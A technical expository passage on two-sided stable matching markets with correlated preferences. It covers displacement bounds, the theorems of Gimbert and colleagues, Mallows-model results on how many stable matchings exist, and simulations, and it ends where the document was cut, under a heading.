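The proposers all get their first choices when they make the offers and their second choices in the receiver-optimal matching. The first three receivers each move up by one place, but w4, the only receiver who follows the common order exactly, moves from her last choice to her first. If we extend the pattern to 100 people on each side, the largest displacement is still 2 and the receivers' average gap is 1.98 places, but the last receiver's gap is 99 places.

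Holzman and Samet also showed that in any stable matching, the ranks that partners give each other differ by at most twice the largest displacement on either side.

To see why, let D be the largest displacement of any receiver. Suppose m ranks his partner w in position a, and she ranks him in position b. She prefers b − 1 other proposers to m, and stability requires each of them to prefer his own partner to w. Each of these proposers ranks w no lower than position a + D, so he ranks his own partner above that position. His partner can be at most D places lower on m's list, so she is in the top a + 2D of that list. These partners and w are b different receivers in the top a + 2D of m's list, so b is at most a + 2D. Exchanging the two sides gives the limit in the other direction.

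This result also limits individual gaps if both sides largely agree. Let D now be the largest displacement on either side. The rank a receiver gives her worst stable partner is within 2D of the rank he gives her, and the same is true of her best stable partner. The ranks these two partners give her differ by at most D, so her gap is at most 5D. In the market of 100, w100 can have a gap of 99 because the proposers disagree widely about the receivers.

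In *The core of roommate problems*, Jaramillo, Kayı and Klijn (2019) proved similar bounds for markets with only one side when a stable matching exists. Their bounds use both maximal and average disagreement, and most cannot be improved.

### A bound that does not grow with the market

If people draw their lists at random, the largest displacement usually grows with the market, because a larger market is more likely to include someone with an unusual opinion. Wang still obtained useful limits by applying Holzman and Samet's theorem to Mallows preferences, a model in which lists vary randomly around a shared order. Gimbert and colleagues used a different approach to bound each receiver's expected gap by a constant that does not depend on market size.

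They number the proposers m1, m2, m3 and so on in a common order, and assume that each receiver draws her list independently. Receivers may use different distributions. For each distance k, the quantity u_k is the greatest odds, over all receivers and all positions i, that a receiver prefers the proposer k places lower:

u_k = the maximum of P(she prefers m_{i+k} to m_i) / P(she prefers m_i to m_{i+k}).

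If u₁ = 1, some receiver is as likely to reverse some pair of adjacent proposers as to keep them in order. If u₁₀ = 0.01, every receiver's odds of reversing any two proposers ten places apart are at most 1 to 100.

The paper's Theorem A states that the expected gap of every receiver who has a partner is at most

(1 + 2 exp(Σ k·u_k)) × Σ k²·u_k,

where both sums run over all distances k from 1 upwards. The proposers' lists can be anything, even lists chosen to make the gap as wide as possible, as long as whoever chooses them cannot see how the receivers' random lists turn out.

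The bound is finite if u_k falls fast enough with distance. Uniform preferences give u_k = 1 at every distance, so both sums grow without limit as the market grows. The theorem also does not apply to the market with the 99-place gap, because some of its receivers are certain to reverse two neighbours, which makes u₁ infinite.

The theorem also requires a condition the paper calls *regularity*. Learning that a receiver prefers one proposer to several others must never raise the probability that she prefers someone else to him. Most models satisfy this, including any in which a receiver gives each proposer an independent random score and ranks them by score.

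In the first of Gimbert and colleagues' three examples, all receivers have the same ranking, so every u_k is zero and the theorem gives a gap of zero.

The second uses *popularity preferences*. A receiver draws her first choice at random with probabilities proportional to the proposers' popularities, then draws her second choice from those who remain, and so on until her list is complete. Each proposer has half the popularity of the one above him, u_k = 2^(−k), so a receiver prefers m1 to m2 with odds of 2 to 1 and m1 to m4 with odds of 8 to 1.

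In the third, a receiver gives proposer m_i the score i plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ, and ranks the lowest score first. With σ = 1, she reverses neighbouring proposers about 24 per cent of the time and proposers three places apart about 1.7 per cent of the time.

The following table gives the bound for these examples, with two values of σ:

| Receivers' lists | Σ k·u_k | Σ k²·u_k | Bound on a receiver's expected gap |
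|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0 | 0 | 0 places |
| Scores with errors, σ = 1 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 3.8 places |
| Scores with errors, σ = 2 | 2.4 | 6.9 | 163 places |
| Popularity halves at each place | 2 | 6 | 95 places |

The figures for the scores come from adding up the exact odds. The paper instead gives a simple formula, 4√π·σ³(1 + 2e^(4σ²)), which is much looser. It gives 781 places for σ = 1 and about a billion for σ = 2.

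These limits do not depend on the size of the market, but they can be too high to be informative. In a market with 100 people on each side, the largest possible gap is 99 places, so a bound of 95 excludes almost nothing. Mauras simulated that case a million times, and the receivers' average gaps were only a few places. The bound also rises very fast with the size of the errors because of the exponential factor.

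Holzman and Samet's bound can give a lower figure for the average. With σ = 2, a rough estimate of a proposer's average displacement is 15 places in a market of 1,000 and 22 in a market of a million. Both are well below 163, but the estimates rise slowly as the market grows and do not limit any one receiver's gap. With σ = 1, the estimates are about 8 and 12 places, so Theorem A's 3.8 is the better limit.

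### How blocks confine stable partners

The proof of Theorem A divides the market into groups whose members can only have stable partners within their own group. It starts from the proposer-optimal matching, with the receivers numbered so that w1 is the partner of m1, w2 the partner of m2, and so on.

Gimbert and colleagues call the first t proposers a *separator* if each of the receivers w1 to wt prefers her partner in the proposer-optimal matching to every later proposer. These receivers do at least as well in any other stable matching, so none of them can be matched with a later proposer. In every stable matching, they are therefore matched with the first t proposers, and the remaining proposers and receivers are matched among themselves.

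The people between two neighbouring lines form a *block*. A receiver's stable partners all belong to her block, so her gap is small if the block is short and she ranks few outsiders between its members.

In an example from Mauras's thesis, lines below m2 and m8 divide ten proposers into three blocks. One receiver's worst stable partner is m6, and her list starts m1, m3, m7, m2, m8, m6. Her stable partners must come from the block m3 to m8, so the best she can get is m3, four places above m6. In general, her gap is at most the size of the block minus one, plus the number of proposers from better blocks whom she ranks below some member of the block but above her worst stable partner. Here the limit is 5 + 1 = 6.

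The search for the lower end of a block starts at some proposer m_n and finds the lowest-placed proposer whom w_n prefers to m_n. If there is none, the block ends at m_n. Otherwise the block extends at least as far down as that proposer, so the search moves down to him and checks the receivers passed on the way. If any of them prefers someone still lower, the search moves down again. It stops when none of the receivers checked prefers anyone further down. A similar search finds the upper end.

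The two sums in the theorem limit the number and length of these jumps. Any line separates at most k pairs of proposers who are k places apart. A pair spoils the line if the upper proposer's partner prefers the lower proposer, and the odds of this are at most u_k, so the probability that no pair spoils the line is at least exp(−Σ k·u_k). This lower bound is e⁻², or about 14 per cent, in the popularity example and about 58 per cent for scores with σ = 1.

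The expected number of jumps is at most the reciprocal, exp(Σ k·u_k), and the average jump covers at most Σ k²·u_k places. Multiplying these limits gives an upper limit on the expected distance to one end of the block, and doubling it covers both ends. Outsiders from better blocks add at most Σ k·u_k places, which is no more than Σ k²·u_k. Adding everything up gives the formula in Theorem A.

Regularity is necessary because running deferred acceptance reveals part of the receivers' lists. By the end, we know that w_n prefers m_n to everyone else who made her an offer. Under regularity, this information cannot raise the probability that she prefers someone lower in the common order over m_n.

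### When most people have only one stable partner

Theorem A limits how much a receiver can gain, but not how many receivers can gain. Theorem B concerns how many can gain, under stronger assumptions: everyone submits a full list, the proposers have uniform preferences, and u_k falls at least exponentially with k, as it does in all three examples. Gimbert and colleagues proved that the expected share of people with more than one stable partner then tends to zero.

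With high probability, no block contains more than some multiple of ln n proposers, and no receiver reverses two proposers who are further apart than that in the common order. If m_i had a second stable partner, she would have to belong to his block, which contains very few of the receivers. Because his list is random, he almost certainly prefers some receiver from far below the block to this second partner. That receiver also prefers him to every proposer in her own block, since he ranks far above all of them in the common order. The two would form a blocking pair, so the second partner cannot be stable.

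The argument fails for proposers near the bottom of the common order, who have few receivers below them. For m_i, the bound on the probability of a second stable partner is proportional to ln n/(n − i) until i gets close to n. Summing these bounds shows that the expected number of people with several stable partners is at most of order (ln n)². Agreement on one side therefore makes opportunities to gain rare. They are nearly universal when both sides have uniform preferences, because only about (ln n)² receivers then have a single stable partner.

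Mauras later extended Theorem B to markets where some receivers are more popular with proposers than others, provided that no receiver is more than P times as popular as another. The share of people with several stable partners is then at most of order P(ln n)²/n. The receivers must still largely agree, since bounded differences in popularity on both sides are not enough to guarantee this bound.

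An earlier version of the paper, *Two-sided matching markets with correlated random preferences have few stable pairs* (2019), stated such results only for popularity preferences and counted *stable pairs*, couples who are matched in at least one stable matching. If each proposer's popularity is a fixed fraction of the popularity of the proposer ranked just above him, the expected number of stable pairs is at most a fixed multiple of n. If the other side also has uniform preferences, the number is close to n, so each person has about one stable partner. The 2021 revision gives a limit of n(1 + ln n) for any popularities that all the receivers share. This limit is close to the number under uniform preferences, so this kind of agreement cannot give people many more stable partners on average than they would have without it.

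### Randomly swapped neighbours

A counterexample from Gimbert and colleagues shows that Theorem B can fail if the proposers also agree about the receivers. In it, each side has a common order, which is divided into neighbouring pairs (first and second, third and fourth, and so on). Each person independently tosses a coin for every pair on the other side to decide whether to swap its members, but never changes the order of the pairs.

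All receivers rank m1 and m2 above the other proposers, and all proposers rank w1 and w2 above the other receivers, so these four match among themselves in every stable matching. The same holds for the next four, and so on down both orders. Each group of four is a separate market with two people on each side and uniform preferences.

Such a market has two stable matchings with probability one eighth, by the direct count given earlier. All four people then have two stable partners, so the expected share of people with more than one stable partner is 12.5 per cent, whatever the size of the market. The gap for each of these people is one place.

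Theorem A applies to this market, with u₁ = 1 and u_k = 0 for every larger distance. Its bound is 1 + 2e, or about 6.4 places, while the true expected gap is one eighth of a place.

With 1,000 people on each side, there are 500 groups, and on average 62.5 of them have two stable matchings. The groups are independent, so a market with 62 such groups has 2⁶², or about 5 × 10¹⁸, stable matchings. With uniform preferences, the average number of stable matchings is only about 2,500, but the average gap is about 138 places instead of one eighth of a place. Mauras gives an extreme version in which every group has two stable matchings. Everyone has two stable partners and there are 2^(n/2) stable matchings, but nobody can gain more than one place.

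Correlation can therefore shrink each person's gap without removing it. In the swapped market, an eighth of the receivers can gain by truncating their lists. Counting these potential manipulators would suggest a persistent problem, while measuring in ranks would suggest almost none.

Theorem B also depends on its other assumptions. If the market consists of groups of four who find only one another acceptable, a constant share of people can have several stable partners even if the receivers largely agree and the proposers' preferences are random. Short lists closed the gap in Immorlica and Mahdian's model because they left some people single, but in this market each group is balanced and everyone has a partner.

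Mauras uses this local balance to explain the difference between the theorem and its counterexamples. When the receivers agree and the proposers do not, a high-placed proposer can attract almost any receiver whose partner ranks below him. This gives him many alternatives outside his block, much as an extra receiver gives the proposers an alternative in Ashlagi and colleagues' unbalanced markets. When both sides agree, he does not want most of the receivers who would leave their partners for him. His realistic choices are then limited to a small group of people at about the same level, with equal numbers on the two sides.

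Mauras also proved a theorem for agreement on both sides. The receivers satisfy the conditions of Theorem A, and each receiver's popularity with the proposers is a fixed fraction λ of that of the receiver above her. All of a proposer's stable partners are then near his own level. The expected value of the largest difference between his position in the common order and theirs is at most

2λ/(1 − λ)³ + 2 exp(Σ k·u_k) × Σ k²·u_k.

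If popularity halves from each place to the next on both sides, this limit is about 97 places for a market of any size. Simulations with 100 people on each side suggest that the true differences are much smaller.

These proofs do not cover every form of close agreement. According to Mauras, Mallows preferences violate regularity, so Theorems A and B do not apply to them directly. Theorem A has a non-probabilistic counterpart in Holzman and Samet's bound on the average gap. In 2021 it was still unknown whether Theorem B has one too.

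## Mallows preferences: many stable matchings, small gaps, 2017 to 2026

Gimbert and colleagues built the market of randomly swapped neighbours as a counterexample, and it had a huge number of stable matchings but a tiny welfare gap. The same combination arises in the Mallows model, a standard way of describing people who broadly agree. When both sides have Mallows preferences, the number of stable matchings grows exponentially with the size of the market. A constant share of people can gain by misreporting, but the average gain is small.

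### The Mallows model

The statistician Colin Mallows proposed the model in 1957 for judges who rank the same items, whose true order is known, and sometimes get pairs the wrong way round. Levy (2017), in *Novel uses of the Mallows model in coloring and matching*, a doctoral thesis, recounts this history and applies the model to stable matching. In a market, the true order becomes a *central order* of the people on one side, and each person on the other side has a list that scatters around it. An *inversion* is a pair of people whom a list puts in the opposite order to the central one. The probability of a list is

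φ^(number of inversions) / Z.

The *dispersion parameter* φ lies between 0 and 1. If φ is 0, everyone's list is the central order, and if φ is 1, all lists are equally likely, so preferences are uniform. In between, each additional inversion of the central order multiplies a list's probability by φ.

The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. For lists of n names, it is

Z = 1 × (1 + φ) × (1 + φ + φ²) × … × (1 + φ + … + φ^(n−1)).

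To see why, build a list by inserting the names one at a time in central order. The first name has only one possible place. The second can go behind the first, which creates no inversion, or in front of it, which creates one. The third can create zero, one or two inversions, and so on. Each insertion contributes one factor, and multiplying out the product gives one term for every possible list. (Wang prints the formula with a wrong denominator, but the paper's worked example uses the right value.)

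With three receivers and φ = 0.5, Z is 1 × 1.5 × 1.75 = 21/8, and a proposer has these chances of each list:

| Proposer's list, best first | Inversions | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| w1, w2, w3 | 0 | 8/21 (38.1%) |
| w1, w3, w2 | 1 | 4/21 (19.0%) |
| w2, w1, w3 | 1 | 4/21 (19.0%) |
| w2, w3, w1 | 2 | 2/21 (9.5%) |
| w3, w1, w2 | 2 | 2/21 (9.5%) |
| w3, w2, w1 | 3 | 1/21 (4.8%) |

A proposer would produce lists with the same distribution by comparing every pair of receivers. Each comparison agrees with the central order with probability 1/(1 + φ), here two thirds, and he starts again whenever his answers form a cycle, such as preferring a to b, b to c, and c to a.

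Mallows showed that the chance of reversing two people depends only on how far apart they are in the central order and on φ, as *Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives* (2024) recounts. The size of the market makes no difference:

| Distance in the central order | Chance of reversal, φ = 0.5 | Chance of reversal, φ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 place | 33% | 47% |
| 3 places | 16% | 44% |
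| 10 places | 0.4% | 32% |
| 50 places | almost zero | 2% |

People with φ = 0.5 therefore disagree about the order of candidates who are close together in the reference ranking, but almost never about two who are ten places apart. With φ = 0.9, disagreements typically span several times as many places, but this range does not grow with the size of the market.

### Why the number of stable matchings grows exponentially

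Levy studied markets with n people on each side, in which both sides have Mallows preferences with the same φ. Hoffman and colleagues published the result in 2023: for any fixed φ strictly between 0 and 1, the logarithm of the number of stable matchings, divided by n, converges to a positive constant. The number is therefore roughly e^(gn), where g depends only on φ and shrinks to zero as φ does. Under uniform preferences, the average number is only about (n ln n)/e.

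The proof lists the people on each side in central order and divides the market at *cutpoints*. Every stable matching pairs the people above a cutpoint with one another, and likewise the people below it. Any stable matching of the upper part can be combined with any stable matching of the lower part to form a stable matching of the whole market, so if one part has three stable matchings and the other has four, the whole market has twelve.

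Hoffman and colleagues give a condition on the lists that guarantees a cutpoint. When a person i places from the line ranks someone j places from it, the error must be less than (i + j)/20 places. People near the line must therefore rank others near it exactly in central order, but larger errors are allowed further away.

Suppose this condition holds, but a stable matching pairs a receiver w, who stands 30 places above the line, with a proposer below it. The group of people more than 20 places above the line contains equal numbers of proposers and receivers. Since w has a partner outside this group, some proposer m in the group must too. By the condition, w prefers m to her own partner. Since the matching is stable, m must prefer his partner to w, although w stands at least ten places higher than that partner. The condition allows an error of this size only if m stands at least 75 places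 above the line.

Now m has a partner far below his own level, so the same argument applies to him. It gives a third person at least 187 places above the line, then a fourth even higher, and so on until no one is left. Therefore no stable matching can pair someone above the line with someone below it. A similar argument shows that any stable matching of one part can be combined with any stable matching of the other to form a stable matching of the whole market.

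Mallows lists look alike everywhere along the order, so every position has the same positive chance of being a cutpoint, except near the two ends. A fixed share of positions are therefore cutpoints, and the blocks between them do not get longer as the market grows. The proof shows only that this share is positive. Its explicit lower bound for φ = 0.5 is about 1 in 10^184,000, but the simulations below suggest that real blocks are short.

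A block can have two stable matchings with only one inversion on each side. If two couples match only among themselves, they have two stable matchings with probability 2φ²/(1 + φ)⁴. This is 9.9 per cent when φ is 0.5, not far below the 12.5 per cent for uniform preferences.

Hoffman and colleagues proved that a fixed share of blocks have at least two stable matchings. Each of these blocks at least doubles the total number of stable matchings, so that number grows exponentially.

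### A constant share of people have several stable partners

In every block with two stable matchings, at least two receivers have different partners in the two matchings. The number of such blocks is proportional to n, so the share of receivers who could gain by truncating their lists does not tend to zero.

The same conclusion follows from the number of stable matchings, without any blocks. If we remove every couple who are together in all stable matchings, k couples remain. The stable matchings of the whole market differ only in how they pair these remaining people, and each matching is still stable when restricted to them. Karlin, Oveis Gharan and Weber proved that a market of k couples has at most C^k stable matchings, where C is a constant. So if the number of stable matchings grows exponentially in n, k must be at least a fixed share of n.

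In Theorem B of Gimbert and colleagues, by contrast, the share tends to zero because proposers with uniform preferences have alternatives far below their own level. A proposer with Mallows preferences and φ = 0.5 almost never likes anyone that far down, so his only alternatives are close to his own level.

The theorem on exponential growth assumes the same φ on both sides. The main steps of the proof seem to need only that both values are below 1, so different values would probably slow the growth rather than stop it.

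### What the simulations found

Brilliantova and Hosseini simulated 1,000 markets for each combination of φ values and found all the stable matchings in each. Most of their results are for 150 people on each side. This table gives the median number of stable matchings:

| φ of the men | φ of the women: 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
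| 0.3 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 8 | 16 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 82 |

The numbers are generally highest when the two sides have similar φ, and Brilliantova and Hosseini conclude that the difference between the two values matters more than their level. There are exceptions. For example, when one side has φ = 0.1, the median is 4 if the other side has φ = 0.3, but only 2 if it also has φ = 0.1. At such low values, conflicts between neighbours are rare, and a little more disagreement creates more of them. A large difference lowers the numbers, probably because the people with more varied tastes can find willing partners outside their own small group, as Mauras argued for markets where only one side agrees.

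Uniform preferences on both sides gave the highest median, but not the largest individual markets. For φ = 0.5 on both sides, Brilliantova and Hosseini also simulated markets with 300 people on each side:

| People on each side | Preferences | Median number of stable matchings | 95% interval | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | Mallows, φ = 0.5 | 16 | 2 to 256 | 1,024 |
| 150 | Uniform | 82 | 32 to 231 | 626 |
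| 300 | Mallows, φ = 0.5 | 144 | 8 to 7,008 | 147,456 |
| 300 | Uniform | 209 | 91 to 567 | 1,262 |

Doubling the size of the market multiplied the median number of stable matchings by nine with Mallows preferences and by about two and a half with uniform ones. At those rates, the Mallows median would overtake the uniform one in markets slightly larger than 300. The maximum of 147,456 equals 2¹⁴ × 3², the number that fourteen independent blocks with two stable matchings each and two blocks with three each would produce.

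In the Mallows model with equal φ, a large market has many stable matchings even when participants tend to agree about who is desirable, contrary to Roth and Peranson's suggestion that such agreement makes the set of stable matchings small. The distance between these matchings can still be small.

### How many people could gain in the simulated markets

Brilliantova and Hosseini also counted *rotations*, the smallest steps from one stable matching to another. In a rotation, a group of proposers forms a circle and each takes the next one's partner. Everyone with more than one stable partner takes part in at least one rotation.

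With φ = 0.5 on both sides, the median number of rotations was 4 for 150 people on each side and 8 for 300, compared with 33 and 60 under uniform preferences. Mallows markets can have more stable matchings despite having fewer rotations, because most of their rotations are independent. Four independent rotations give 2⁴ = 16 stable matchings, which is the median for the smaller market. Under uniform preferences, many rotations can happen only after others, which leaves far fewer combinations.

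These counts give a rough estimate of how many receivers could gain by truncating their lists. A rotation involves at least two couples, so four independent rotations involve at least eight receivers, or about 5 per cent of 150. Eight rotations among 300 couples give the same share. This is consistent with the theory that the share stays constant as the market grows, although two market sizes are a weak test.

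A share of 5 per cent is far below the 95 per cent for uniform preferences in a market of 1,000, but about 50 times the share of applicants affected by the choice of procedure in the residency match. Mallows preferences with φ = 0.5 on both sides and full lists therefore do not reproduce the residency data. Short lists or different degrees of agreement on the two sides would lower the share.

Brilliantova and Hosseini describe the welfare gap in their simulations as small for both sides, whether or not the two φ values were equal. They infer that Mallows markets may be less open to manipulation than uniform ones. They did not test this by submitting false lists, but for a typical receiver acting alone, the inference follows from the theorem that a receiver can gain no more than her personal gap by misreporting.

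When the two sides' φ values were between 0.1 and 1 and clearly differed, the side that agreed more (the one with the lower φ) had a worse average rank in its best stable matching than the other side had in its worst, so letting it make the offers could not reverse the gap. For instance, if all the men rank the women in the same order, the men's average rank is exactly (n + 1)/2 in every complete matching, because each woman contributes her position in that order. The women disagree, so many of them can get a man they rank higher than most other women do.

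For the same reason, average ranks are poor in all Mallows markets. The lowest median total in the simulations, at φ = 0.9 on both sides, corresponds to an average rank of 55 out of 150. With uniform preferences, a compromise matching in a market of 150 would give both sides an average rank of about 12.

### Partners stand at similar places in the central order

Hoffman and colleagues conjectured that, in the Mallows model, people generally get partners of similar standing to their own, and that a woman's best and worst stable partners have similar ranks. Wang (2026) proved versions of both conjectures that allow the two sides to have different values of φ, as long as both values stay fixed below 1 while the market grows.

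Wang's argument starts from an upper bound of 2φ^d on the probability that someone ranks a particular person d or more places away from that person's central position. A balanced market has 2n lists of n names each, so if both sides have the same φ, the probability that this happens at least once in the market is at most 4n²φ^d. With φ = 0.5 and 1,000 people on each side, this is below 1 per cent when d is 29, so in at least 99 per cent of such markets nobody is more than 28 places from their central position on any list. This limit grows like ln n, so a tenfold increase in the size of the market adds only about seven places.

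If no list ranks anyone more than 28 places from their position in the central order, two lists' ranks of the same person differ by at most 56. By Holzman and Samet's theorem, the ranks that two stable partners give each other then differ by at most twice that, or 112. Each partner's position in the central order is within 28 places of the rank the other gives them, so their central positions differ by at most 168.

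In a market of 1,000, a difference of 168 places is still 17 per cent of the order. With a million people on each side, the same calculation gives 288 places, or 0.03 per cent. Wang's main theorem is that, as the market grows, this percentage tends to zero with high probability for every couple in every stable matching at once. Economists call this pairing of similarly ranked people *assortative matching*. Gary Becker had explained it in markets where partners can divide their joint gains through payments, and Wang's theorem gives an explanation for markets without payments.

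Wang also finds that the ratio of a side's average rank in its worst stable matching to its average rank in its best tends to 1. Under uniform preferences in a balanced market, this ratio grows without limit.

The result also holds when the sides are unequal, as long as the number of extra people grows no faster than some power of n. The two sides' average ranks still approach each other, so the short side's advantage disappears by this measure. Unlike under uniform preferences, the receivers who stay single are near the bottom of the central order, and only proposers near the bottom would consider them.

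### Why a ratio near 1 is a weak test

With fixed φ, the ratio would tend to 1 even if the matchings were not stable. The receivers roughly agree about each proposer, so whoever gets m400 ranks him at about 400. If everyone in a balanced market is matched, the receivers' average rank is therefore close to the average of the numbers from 1 to n, which is (n + 1)/2. This is true whether the pairs are random or the best proposer is paired with the worst receiver, the second best with the second worst, and so on. Any two complete matchings thus have a ratio close to 1 in a large market.

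The averages don't show what happens to individuals. When the best receiver and the worst exchange partners, one loses about as many places as the other gains, so the average barely changes. Wang's theorem about couples does depend on stability. It rules out such exchanges and so limits each person's gap. In the market of 1,000, a receiver ranks every stable partner within 28 + 112 = 140 places of her own central position, so her best and worst stable partners are at most 280 places apart. With a million people on each side, the limit is 480 places. Both limits hold for everyone in at least 99 per cent of markets.

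The average gap has a much lower limit. By the bound in the previous section, it is at most the proposers' average displacement, which the probability 2φ^d also limits. With φ = 0.5 and 1,000 receivers, the largest error any receiver makes about a given proposer is at most 12 places on average. The expected displacement is at most twice that, so the receivers' expected average gap is at most 24 places. For a million receivers, the limit is 44. These limits hold whatever the proposers' lists are, because the argument uses only the receivers' agreement.

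These limits depend strongly on φ. With φ = 0.9, they are about 162 places for a market of 1,000 and 293 for a market of a million. Under uniform preferences, the gaps are about 138 and 72,400 places, so the limit for φ = 0.9 is below the uniform gap only in the larger market. Wang describes uniform preferences as a "knife-edge" case that even weak agreement would overturn, but the weaker the agreement, the larger the market must be for this to happen.

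The average gap in ranks also stays above a positive constant while the ratio tends to 1, because a constant share of receivers have several stable partners and each of these receivers has a gap of at least one place.

By the estimate above, at least about 5 per cent of receivers in the simulated markets with φ = 0.5 had several stable partners. If these receivers typically move by one or two places, the average gap is around 0.1 places. The gap would probably stay near that level in larger markets, since most blocks remain short, but neither Wang nor Hoffman and colleagues prove a constant limit.

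### Why the earlier constant bound does not apply

Theorem A of Gimbert and colleagues does not cover Mallows preferences, because it requires regularity. Under Mallows preferences, the odds of a reversal fall fast enough with distance, but regularity fails because learning that a receiver prefers one proposer to several others can make her more likely to rank a different proposer above him.

With φ = 0.5, for example, a receiver prefers m4 to m1 with probability 17/105, or 16.2 per cent. Suppose we learn that she ranks the other seven in the order m1, m8, m7, m6, m5, m3, m2. m4 could then go in any of eight places. Putting him first, ahead of m1, creates three inversions, and the other places create between two and six. Weighting each place by one half raised to its number of inversions gives him a probability of 8/45, or 17.8 per cent, of coming first. The probability rises because m5 to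 m8, who usually rank below m4, come directly after m1. If m4 is not first, he probably comes behind some of them, and each one he comes behind adds an inversion, which makes the list less likely.

Putting the Mallows odds into the theorem's formula anyway shows how loose the result would be. For φ = 0.5, the odds u₁, u₂ and u₃ are 0.5, 0.31 and 0.19, and the two sums are

Σ k·u_k ≈ 3.24 and Σ k²·u_k ≈ 12.6.

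The formula then gives (1 + 2e^3.24) × 12.6, or about 660 places. This limit has not been proved for Mallows preferences. It also would not have ruled out any gap in the simulated markets, because no gap can exceed 299 places when each side has 300 people. The displacement-based limit on the average gap grows with n, but it is below 660 in any market that could exist.

### Uniform and Mallows preferences compared

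The table below compares balanced markets with 1,000 people on each side and full lists. The Mallows column assumes φ = 0.5 on both sides. Its main figures are rough extrapolations from Brilliantova and Hosseini's simulations, in which the median number of stable matchings doubled for about every 40 people added to each side. The limits in brackets follow from the displacement argument and apply to expected averages.

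| Measure | Uniform, 1,000 on each side | Uniform, as the market grows | Mallows, 1,000 on each side | Mallows, as the market grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of stable matchings | about 2,500 on average | average grows like n ln n | tens of millions | grows exponentially |
| Receivers who could gain by truncating | about 95% | tends to 100% | about 5% | stays above a positive constant |
| Average gap in ranks | 138 places | grows like n/ln n | about 0.1 places (at most 24) | stays above a positive constant and grows no faster than ln n |
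| Ratio of worst to best average rank | 21 | grows like n/(ln n)² | about 1.0002 (at most about 1.05) | tends to 1 |
| Percentile gap | 13.8% | shrinks like 1/ln n | about 0.01% (at most 2.4%) | shrinks at least as fast as (ln n)/n |

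## Whether the Mallows result depends on how φ is scaled, 2023 to 2026

Wang concludes that even a weak correlation removes the difference between the two extreme matchings. This conclusion depends on φ staying constant as the market grows, but the level of agreement can change even when φ does not.

### Why a fixed φ means growing agreement

In *Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives*, presented in 2023 and extended in 2024, Niclas Boehmer, Piotr Faliszewski and Sonja Kraiczy measure agreement by the share of pairs that a list puts in the opposite order to the central one. For a list of n names, the expected number of such inversions is

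nφ/(1 − φ) − Σ iφ^i/(1 − φ^i),

where the sum runs over i from 1 to n.

The formula follows from building the list by inserting names in central order. Once the list is long, each new name is placed ahead of φ/(1 − φ) existing names on average, which is one name for φ = 0.5 and nine for φ = 0.9. The first term is this average multiplied by n, and the sum corrects for the early names, which are inserted when the list is still short. With φ fixed, the number of inversions therefore grows at most in proportion to n, while the number of pairs grows like n². The share of pairs out of order falls towards zero as n grows, so the lists approach unanimity.

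Boehmer and four co-authors had proposed a remedy in 2021, the *normalised dispersion parameter*, or norm-φ. It is the expected number of inversions divided by n(n − 1)/4, the expected number under uniform preferences. Norm-φ is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when preferences are uniform, and half its value is the expected share of pairs out of order. To draw lists, a researcher chooses norm-φ and finds the φ that produces it for the given list length.

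| Names on each list | norm-φ if φ = 0.5 | norm-φ if φ = 0.9 | φ needed for norm-φ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| 150 | 0.026 | 0.22 | 0.963 |
| 1,000 | 0.004 | 0.035 | 0.9943 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000004 | 0.00004 | 0.999994 |

Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy proved that if norm-φ stays constant as n grows, φ approaches 1 at rate 1/n, and n(1 − φ) tends to a constant that depends only on norm-φ. Solving their equation for this constant gives about 1.9 for norm-φ = 0.8, 5.7 for 0.5 and 18 for 0.2.

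### The scale for 150 names

Most of the simulations by Brilliantova and Hosseini had 150 people on each side. With φ = 0.5, a list of 150 names has 150 − 2.7 = 147.3 expected inversions among 11,175 pairs. That is 1.3 per cent of the pairs, so norm-φ is 0.026. With φ = 0.9, the expected number is 1,350 − 143.5 = 1,206.5, or 10.8 per cent of the pairs, and norm-φ is 0.216. The same formula gives the other values:

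| φ | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| norm-φ | 0.003 | 0.011 | 0.026 | 0.061 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.83 | 1 |

Values of φ spaced evenly from 0.1 to 0.9 therefore all fall in the lowest 22 per cent of the scale, and going straight from 0.9 to 1 skips the rest. The small gaps in these simulations are evidence about markets with strong agreement. Brilliantova and Hosseini also ran a finer series from φ = 0.90 to 0.99, which covers much of the missing range, but they used it to compare the two sides' ranks and did not report each side's gap.

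Comparisons between market sizes have a similar problem. With φ fixed at 0.5, going from 150 to 300 people on each side halves norm-φ, from 0.026 to 0.013. The markets then differ in level of agreement as well as size, and a difference in their results could be due to either.

### Which version fits real rankings

Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy looked for collections of rankings whose lengths vary widely, and found three:

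- weekly rankings of American college football teams by different media outlets, some covering only the upper division and some covering both divisions
- daily Spotify charts, grouped by country and month, with only the songs that appeared every day
- stage results of the Tour de France, with only the riders who finished every stage.

Finding the best-fitting central order is computationally hard, so they used a substitute measure of disagreement that also runs from 0 to 1. In all three collections, this measure stayed roughly constant as the number of alternatives changed, whereas with a fixed φ it would have fallen as that number grew.

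Estimating φ directly from Spotify charts gives about 0.6 for charts with 50 to 60 songs and about 0.8 for charts with 160 songs, as if listeners' tastes were more varied for the longer charts. By the formula, both estimates correspond to a norm-φ of about 0.10.

The football rankings allow a second test. As the number of teams grows, a fixed φ keeps the top team's share of first places nearly constant, while a fixed norm-φ keeps its average position constant relative to the length of the list. The most frequent winner came first in 59 per cent of rankings of about 125 teams and 49 per cent of rankings of about 245. When the researchers cut the longer rankings down to the upper division, the share was 63 per cent, so a difference between the outlets does not explain the fall. The winner's average position was about 1 per cent of the way down the list in all three cases.

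None of the three collections comes from a matching market. The items ranked in each also have a plausible true order, such as teams by strength, whereas applicants may disagree about hospitals because they want different things.

### When a fixed φ is the right choice

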